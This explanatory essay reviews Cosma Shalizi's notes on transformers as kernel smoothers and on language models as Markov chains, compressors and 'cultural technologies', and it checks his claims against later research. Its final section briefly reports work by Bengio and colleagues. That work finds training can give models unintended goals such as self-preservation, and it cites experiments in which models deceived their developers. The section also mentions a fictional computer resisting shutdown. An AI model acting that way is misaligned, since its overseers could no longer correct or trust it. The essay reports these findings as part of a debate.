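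Tsai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of kernel matters by training transformers to translate German into English and to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. BLEU measures how closely translations match human ones, and higher is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, and lower is better. "Shared" means that w₁ = w₂, which makes the kernel symmetric.

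| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u·v | training failed | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| Squared, (u·v)² | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

They blame the linear kernel's failure on its negative values, which a kernel smoother does not allow. The exponential and Gaussian kernels did about equally well, whether the matrices were shared or separate. The differences in their results are too small to mean much, because each figure comes from the best of five training runs.

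The kernel view was more useful for understanding how transformers handle word order. Shuffling the data points doesn't change a kernel smoother's output, so a transformer needs another source of information about position. The original design adds a vector for each position to the token's vector. Shalizi describes this step as averaging and offers no reason for it beyond "Because, that's why."

Tsai and colleagues instead multiplied a kernel for content by a kernel for position. This gave a perplexity of 24.28, compared with 30.97 for the original design. Their model did about as well as Transformer-XL, an existing model that also multiplies two kernels, but used a third fewer attention parameters. Leaving position out gave 30.92, so the original method of adding vectors did not help on this task. Even without it, the model gets some information about order because it can attend only to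 earlier positions. In translation, where part of the model sees the whole sentence, leaving position out cut BLEU from 34.71 to 14.47.

### Where the match is loose

The kernel exp(u·v) does not meet Shalizi's own definition, because it isn't always largest when u = v. For the query (1, 0), the key (2, 0) scores e², more than the e that an identical key gets. The reason is visible if we write the kernel as

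exp(u·v) = exp(‖u‖²/2) × exp(‖v‖²/2) × exp(−‖u − v‖²/2)

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between the vectors. The factor for the query's length cancels when we divide by the sum, but the factor for each key's length stays. Attention is therefore Gaussian smoothing that gives extra weight to longer keys for every query.

If all the keys have the same length, this factor cancels too. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, use this to show that attention is exactly Gaussian smoothing when the vectors have length one. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, argue that attention needs this normalisation to be a proper local smoother. Engineers had already adopted it because it makes training more stable.

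With the matrices, K departs further from the definition. If w₁ and w₂ differ, K(u, v) need not equal K(v, u), and the best match need not resemble the query at all. Suppose that in the example w₁ rotates the keys a quarter-turn clockwise and w₂ leaves the query unchanged. The key (0, 1) then gets the largest weight. Training sets the matrices, so it determines what counts as "similar".

*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out the related difference that attention learns its similarity matrix from the outputs, while the classical smoother uses only geometric distance. The difference is partly one of degree, since statisticians often choose the kernel's width by checking predictions against known outputs, though the width is one number rather than a whole matrix.

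The most important difference is in the values. In regression, smoothing averages out the noise in the outputs to estimate the true function. In self-attention, the model calculates the values from the same vectors as the keys, and these values aren't noisy observations of a true function. Theorems about how fast kernel smoothing approaches the truth therefore don't automatically apply to self-attention.

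Memory Mosaics, a design that Santos and colleagues build on, comes closer to real regression. Each stored value includes information about the token that came next, so the model predicts the next token from those that followed similar points earlier in the text.

The match with kernel smoothing also covers only one attention head with its matrices already fixed. A full transformer adds the smoothed vectors to the originals, normalises them, passes them through an ordinary feed-forward network and repeats these steps over many layers. The formula also does not explain how training finds good matrices. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) studies this question and identifies where its assumptions guarantee that training reaches the best solution and where they do not.

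### Why the matrices are hard to interpret

Shalizi uses the kernel form to show that w₁ and w₂ are not identified. Let o be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that oᵀo is the identity. Then

(ow₁u) · (ow₂v) = uᵀw₁ᵀoᵀow₂v = w₁u · w₂v

so replacing both matrices changes none of the predictions. In the worked example, a quarter-turn anticlockwise changes the query to (0, 1) and the keys to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), but the dot products are still 1, 0 and −1. This is the rotation argument that fails for most hidden layers, and it works here because no nonlinear function comes between the two matrices.

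Looking only at the product w = w₁ᵀw₂ doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the model also learns the token vectors. Replacing every x by rx and w by r⁻ᵀwr⁻¹, for any invertible matrix r, again leaves the kernel unchanged. A full transformer allows fewer such replacements, because its normalisation step treats each coordinate separately and most choices of r would disturb it.

Individual coordinates of queries and keys therefore have no fixed meaning, and neither do individual entries of w₁ and w₂. The attention weights are safer to interpret because they are the same in every equivalent version. Shalizi adds that these symmetries, like those of other networks, may at least make good parameter settings easier to find.

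### Two kinds of kernel method

Kernel smoothing is different from the "kernel machines" that were popular in machine learning in the 1990s, though readers who remember those may mistake attention for one. Shalizi distinguishes the two methods in a blog post adapted from his teaching, *How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods* (2026). Both took the word "kernel" from integrals in mathematical physics. Kernel smoothing grew out of signal processing in the 1950s, when statisticians found that averaging over neighbouring frequencies made noisy radio spectra much more stable.

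A kernel machine predicts with

Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where training sets the coefficients αᵢ once and for all. For suitable symmetric kernels, K(x, z) = Σⱼ λⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(z), where the φⱼ are fixed functions and there may be infinitely many of them. The prediction is then a weighted sum of all these functions, though nobody has to calculate them one by one. In kernel smoothing, by contrast, the weight on each output changes with x, because of the sum in the denominator.

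Shalizi leaves it as an exercise to prove that neither method reduces to the other, but a simple case shows the difference. If every known output is 1, a Gaussian smoother predicts 1 everywhere, while any finite sum of Gaussian kernels falls toward zero far from the data.

The kernel exp(u·v) belongs to both families. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) uses this to connect attention to the second family, but it has to allow kernels that are not symmetric and that break other rules of the standard theory.

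### What the kernel view has yielded

In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, which Shalizi recommends, Rigollet (2025) studies the combined effect of many attention layers. He treats tokens as points on a sphere and depth as time, so each point keeps moving towards a kernel-weighted average of all the points. This is a continuous version of mean shift, an old clustering algorithm in which points move towards where they are most crowded.

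In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at the same point. Before that, the tokens can form several clusters, which can last for a time that grows exponentially with β, the number that multiplies the dot products.

Rigollet also explains two engineering choices. In a symmetric special case, tokens merge exponentially fast if the model normalises vectors after attention. If it normalises them before attention, they merge much more slowly, with a gap that shrinks like 1/t² at depth t. This fits engineers' experience that normalising first makes better use of many layers. He also shows that β should grow like the logarithm of the text's length, for the same reason that the matching key among 1,000 needed a larger multiplier. Some models, including Qwen, already scale attention this way.

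His model leaves out the feed-forward networks, the learned matrices and the restriction to earlier positions. But measurements on ALBERT, a real language model, show its token vectors becoming more alike from layer to layer.

Santos and colleagues show that some existing forms of sparse attention are smoothers whose kernels are exactly zero beyond a certain distance. One of these, sparsemax, puts all the weight on the first key in the worked example, so Shalizi's complaint that every vector gets some weight does not apply to it.

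They tested such kernels in Memory Mosaics. On a recall task with texts 32 times longer than those in training, the best one got 61% of answers exactly right, compared with 27% for a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest keys. On ordinary children's stories, their advantage over the usual kernel nearly disappeared in the deepest models. All the models had under a billion parameters.

In another test, models had to work out the rules of small artificial languages. With 1,000 training examples, Memory Mosaics with the usual Gaussian kernel reached 93.9% accuracy, while a standard transformer reached 54.5%. With 40,000 examples, they were equally accurate. A design closer to real kernel regression can evidently learn from less data, at least on a task like this.

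Kernel smoothing amounts to fitting a constant near the new input, and statisticians often fit a straight line there instead. Wang and colleagues derive new forms of attention from that idea. They also show that linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, is least-squares regression that ignores the correlations between the coordinates of the keys.

Shalizi asks in his notebook why several attention heads work better than one. They might make up for each other's errors, or they might improve the chance that one kernel is useful. Fokoué (2026) argues for the first explanation in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*. He treats the heads as estimates of the same function, so averaging them reduces error if they differ enough.

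His proof assumes independent data, but text data are not independent. He also claims that heads with perpendicular key matrices have uncorrelated errors. This is doubtful because the heads average the same noisy outputs with positive weights, so they share some of the noise. Shalizi's question is still open.

Shalizi says that the kernel view "takes nothing away" from the engineering achievement. He points out that many able people promoted kernel methods in machine learning for years without producing anything like today's language models. The comparison is inexact because much of that work was on kernel machines, but nobody had used kernel smoothing to build a chatbot either.

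The experiments by Tsai and colleagues suggest that the exact choice of kernel does not explain attention's success, since the exponential and Gaussian kernels did about equally well. Nadaraya and Watson did not have a similarity measure learned from huge amounts of text and applied repeatedly through many layers. Shalizi finds it humbling that statisticians had been doing a key step for decades, and he wonders what else they are missing about tools they think they understand.

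## What do the notebooks say language models are, and how have their doubts fared?

*"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* describes language models in two ways. The first description is statistical and treats a language model as a finite-order Markov model, whose next-symbol probabilities depend only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. The second comes from the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik, who regards these models as a "cultural technology", more like a library catalogue than a mind. Shalizi raises several doubts alongside these descriptions, and research since 2023 has tested most of those doubts.

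### A Markov model with a long context

A language model uses only the most recent text, up to a maximum context length. Markov models of language are old, and simple enough that students write them in a first programming course. The usual version counts how often each word follows each sequence of k words in the training text, and it fails on sequences that do not appear there.

A long context will almost never have appeared in the training text. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that GPT-3 has about 10^9632 possible transitions between contexts, while its training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. The neural network handles unseen contexts by treating similar contexts alike. Shalizi writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has got comparable results from the older Markov models.

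The description implies that if a model generates text for long enough, the prompt will drop out of its context and the text should settle into a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Shalizi suggested this in 2023, adding that it might be "depressing and/or terrifying" to see such text. Zekri and colleagues proved that exactly one such distribution exists. The main reason is that the model gives every token some probability, however small, so any full context can eventually follow any other.

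Reaching it may take a very long time. They trained a toy model with two tokens and a context of three, and varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. The model settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. Many chatbots also never draw the least likely tokens, which removes the guarantee.

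### One bit of memory

Shalizi's favourite example of what a Markov model cannot do is the "even process". A machine in state A tosses a fair coin. On tails it emits 0 and stays in A. On heads it emits 1 and moves to state B, where it always emits another 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length. Predicting the next symbol takes only one bit of memory, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

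A model that sees only the last k symbols can work out the machine's state by counting back to the last 0, but not if all k symbols are 1s. For even k, a run of k 1s requires k/2 heads in a row, whichever state the machine starts in, so this happens with probability 2^(−k/2), or 1 in 32 for k = 10. The model's best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is then 2/3, when the true probability is either 1/2 or 1. Averaged over the whole sequence, this adds about 0.008 bits per symbol to the 0.667 bits that even a perfect predictor needs. With k = 1,000, the model would almost never lose track of the state.

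So the example shows little loss of accuracy, and Shalizi objects mostly to the waste. A table of contexts for k = 10 needs 232 entries to describe a process with two states, and he expects larger models with more data to keep adding special rules without ever reaching the simple description.

This is true of a table, but a transformer can calculate within its context. In a 2022 paper that Shalizi recommends, Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce the states of any finite-state machine over a sequence of fixed length, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the length. Trained transformers did find such solutions, but these were brittle on unfamiliar sequences.

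A model can also write down what it needs to remember. To track whether a count is even or odd through a very long document, it can keep a running tally in its output or in a file and read it back later. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory can simulate a universal computer, a result that Shalizi says does not surprise him. The Markov description is still correct for the model alone, but it describes poorly what a model with files can do.

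### The Lempel–Ziv proposal

Shalizi thinks explaining the success of language models requires finding out what older methods could do with the same resources. In *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc*, he wondered in September 2022 about a "truly capacious" version of Lempel–Ziv, the compression method behind gzip and similar programs. He develops this idea into an experiment in the language-model notebook.

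The version he has in mind, LZ78, splits a text into phrases, each the shortest one not yet in its dictionary. For example, it splits "abababa" into a, b, ab and aba. Each phrase is an old one plus at most one added symbol, so the program needs to record only the old phrase's number and the added symbol. Repetitive text has a shorter code because it splits into longer phrases.

Any such code can serve as a language model. If a compressor uses ℓ(x) bits for a text x, we can assign x the probability 2^(−ℓ(x)). The probability that symbol a comes next is then

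2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xa))

If adding an "e" lengthens the code by one bit, "e" has a probability of 1/2, and if adding a "z" lengthens it by six bits, "z" has a probability of 1/64. A program can generate text by drawing symbols with these probabilities.

Shalizi proposes to give Lempel–Ziv as much memory for its dictionary as a large language model has for its weights, train it on the same text, and put it in a chatbot. He calls the result "this horrible thing GLLZ". He expects its perplexity to be comparable to the neural network's because Lempel–Ziv is universal, meaning that for any stationary ergodic source, its code length per symbol approaches the theoretical minimum as the text grows. But he concedes that even the whole web may not be enough text for that.

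Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) come close to the proposal in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. In their tests, gzip reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, and the language model Chinchilla 70B reduced it to 8.3%, not counting the model's weights, which take up 140 times as much space as the text. They also used both to complete half-finished images, and gzip's completions were much noisier.

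However, they used ordinary gzip, which looks back at most 32 kilobytes, while Chinchilla's weights fill about 140 gigabytes. Gzip also wasn't given Chinchilla's training text to build a dictionary from. The comparison therefore doesn't show what Lempel–Ziv could do with equal resources.

Sagan and Weissman (2024) later removed the limit on the dictionary. In *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, they trained LZ78 on up to 500 megabytes of text, which took six minutes. Trained on children's stories, it produced sentences like "He thought it was fun to see the dentist was not fun." They write that neural networks generally do better with the same data, but they expect LZ78 to do better if both get the same small amount of computing.

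Infini-gram, a 2024 system that Shalizi also recommends, comes closer in scale. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues indexed five trillion tokens and predicted each next token from whatever followed the longest matching context. The predictions were right 47% of the time, and combining the system with neural models greatly reduced their perplexity.

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment. Given the results so far, a tie in perplexity looks unlikely to me. Lempel–Ziv treats two contexts that differ by one early word as unrelated, so it has to learn separately what follows each. But Infini-gram's 47% suggests that plain lookup can account for a good part of next-token prediction.

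### Does predicting the next token uncover structure?

Shalizi thinks predicting the next token is a more powerful goal than it sounds, though a common objection to language models is that they learn only to do this. In 2001 he and James Crutchfield proved that a predictor will be right arbitrarily far ahead if it gets the distribution of the next symbol exactly right and can update its state from the old state and the latest symbol. The smallest such predictor also reveals much about the process that produces the symbols. He calls it "a fascinating and important question" whether language models learn anything like this smallest predictor.

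He strongly recommends a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. To test further whether they had learned the underlying street map, Vafa and colleagues checked whether a model treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. The model trained on shortest routes did so only about 10% of the time. It also recognised only about 20% of the continuations that are possible from one intersection but not from another.

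The map implied by the model's answers had impossible streets, some passing over others. When the researchers forced random detours on 1% of turns, one model's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A model trained on random walks through the city did much better on the tests of structure, so the variety of the training data matters as well as the method.

Adam Shai and colleagues got a more encouraging result the same year. They trained small transformers on the output of machines with hidden states, like the even process. An ideal observer of such a machine assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. For one machine with three states, the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's probabilities from the network's internal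 vectors, and the predictions reproduced the fractal.

In a second machine, different beliefs about the hidden state often lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still distinguished these beliefs, although it could have predicted the next symbol well without doing so. Distances between its internal vectors closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

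Next-token training can therefore recover hidden structure, at least for a tiny machine with ample data. The regression shows that the information is present in the network, but not how the network uses it. The taxi models show that nearly perfect next-token accuracy doesn't establish that a model has learned the right structure.

### A catalogue that writes new text

In Gopnik's view, language models change how people pass on what they know, as writing, printing and library catalogues do. Shalizi calls this the "most promising and attractive" way of thinking about the models. Prompting a model is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. The comparison is loose because the model generates new text and can't store its whole training corpus.

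Shalizi helped to develop the idea in a 2025 paper in *Science* with Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* calls the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and describes the models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. His essay expanding on the paper, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), gives the example of a job-application letter. Someone who gets a chatbot to write one is drawing on hundreds or thousands of earlier letters that other people wrote.

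In the essay, Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is what a community has stored in alphabets, conventions and standard forms. He argues that models have learned nearly all of these forms and make stored intellect available, but not creative intelligence. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since standard forms make scientific papers easier to write and read.

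In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he illustrates retrieval with a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training passages had most influenced a model's output. He identifies one passage as coming from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. But the same study found that as models grew, the influences became more abstract and shared less wording with the output, which fits a catalogue less well.

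Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised a serious objection in 2024. They first defend the view against an easy complaint, that models write new sentences. A new sentence can still get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. New names are harder to explain. If a model finds an undescribed pattern in data, names it, and keeps using the name correctly, the name's meaning can't come from earlier authors, because none of them used that name for that pattern. One explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the pattern.

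Interpretationism, a view in philosophy, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, so models might have them without being conscious. Shalizi's first reaction was that the paper is "very unconvincing", though he notes that he should read it carefully. A defender of the catalogue view could reply that the user gives the name its meaning by adopting it, but this is less plausible when a model names things while working alone.

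Shalizi's own argument that models aren't agents has a different weakness. He says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. That describes a model trained only to imitate text, but developers now also reward models for completing tasks, which moves their output away from the training text, and connect them to programs that carry out the models' commands. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training on human feedback changes the distribution of a model's output, but he doesn't discuss in the essay what this means for agency.

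### Are the answers in the training data?

In his language-model notebook, Shalizi warns that people forget how much text these models were trained on. Developers describe their training data badly, and he suspects that they have only a vague idea of what is in it. Some websites, for example, collect university problem sets with solutions. He concludes that "a lot of" surprising ability will be due to answers that were already in the training data.

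He had good evidence for this in 2023. Kent Chang and colleagues removed a character's name from short passages of novels and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, and people could not do the task. GPT-4 was right 98% of the time for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% for the first Harry Potter book.

Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues investigated how Google's PaLM had learned to translate without being deliberately trained to, and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its training data. Removing such text made small models much worse at translation, but the effect was smaller in larger models.

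Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed a subtler effect. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so familiarity with the answer was helping. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1 did much better but still had more trouble with unlikely sentences.

A fair test of the suspicion needs problems whose answers nobody has published. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of which a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49. Several of its answers at first seemed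 wrong, but they were right and the human solutions had errors, so those answers, at least, can't have come from the human solutions.

The methods for such proofs and calculations are in the literature, so these results are compatible with Shalizi's idea of stored intellect. They are much harder to reconcile with his essay *Feral Library Card Catalogs*, which says that models "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems", and that their apparent reasoning and planning are by-products of text prediction.

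Later models have also overtaken some of the papers he recommends:

- Konstantine Arkoudas argued in "GPT-4 Can't Reason" (2023) that the model failed at elementary logic and arithmetic. Shalizi agreed, noting that "reasoning" here just means valid deduction. By that definition current models can reason, since they write long mathematical proofs that pass a computer check of every step.
- Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2023 that language models cannot plan. GPT-4 solved only about a third of his group's block-stacking problems. A year later the group found that o1-preview solved 97.8%, though only 52.8% when they disguised the same problems with misleading words.

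Both were reasonable about GPT-4 but are out of date as descriptions of language models in general. The recommended papers about faulty tests have aged better. In 2023, three MIT students examined a claim that GPT-4 could get a perfect score on MIT's mathematics and computing courses. They found that some prompts contained the answers and that the procedure let the model retry until it was right, flaws that would make the test worthless for any model.

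### The millenarian charge

Shalizi thinks it "obvious" that people who expect AI to bring about the end of the world are a millenarian movement, meaning one that awaits a sudden and total transformation, often with a last judgement. He is criticizing the rationalist community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he mocks the idea that a future AI will punish those who hindered its arrival. That idea comes from a 2010 thought experiment, Roko's basilisk, and most people who worry about AI catastrophe don't rely on it.

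He says he can't take the movement seriously enough to bother refuting it. He grants that automated decision-making raises serious ethical and political issues, and that language models raise some of their own. One is whether people should reach "the library of human knowledge" through a noisy sample of the web, adjusted to suit computer scientists and investors in California.

In his essay on card catalogues, Shalizi complains that some people reason as if a quantity that keeps increasing must go to infinity, perhaps even in finite time. He is right that this is a fallacy, since 1 − 1/t increases forever without ever reaching 1. But a system wouldn't need infinite intelligence to be dangerous.

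Farrell and Shalizi (2026) continue the historical criticism in *AI as Social Technology*, tracing current debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and comparing hopes for human-level AI to alchemy. This history may explain why stories about AI appeal to people, but predictions that resemble myths can still be correct.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, defends the concern in a 2025 paper. He and his colleagues argue that training systems to imitate people and to earn rewards can give them goals nobody intended, including self-preservation. They cite experiments in which models deceived their developers, and they object to giving such systems more freedom to act.

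Shalizi writes that fearing uncontrollable AI makes as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He uses an example from Clarke's novel, in which a computer resists being switched off. The comparison is limited, though, because a model that continues such a story, unlike a catalogue that lists it, may now be able to run commands on a real computer.
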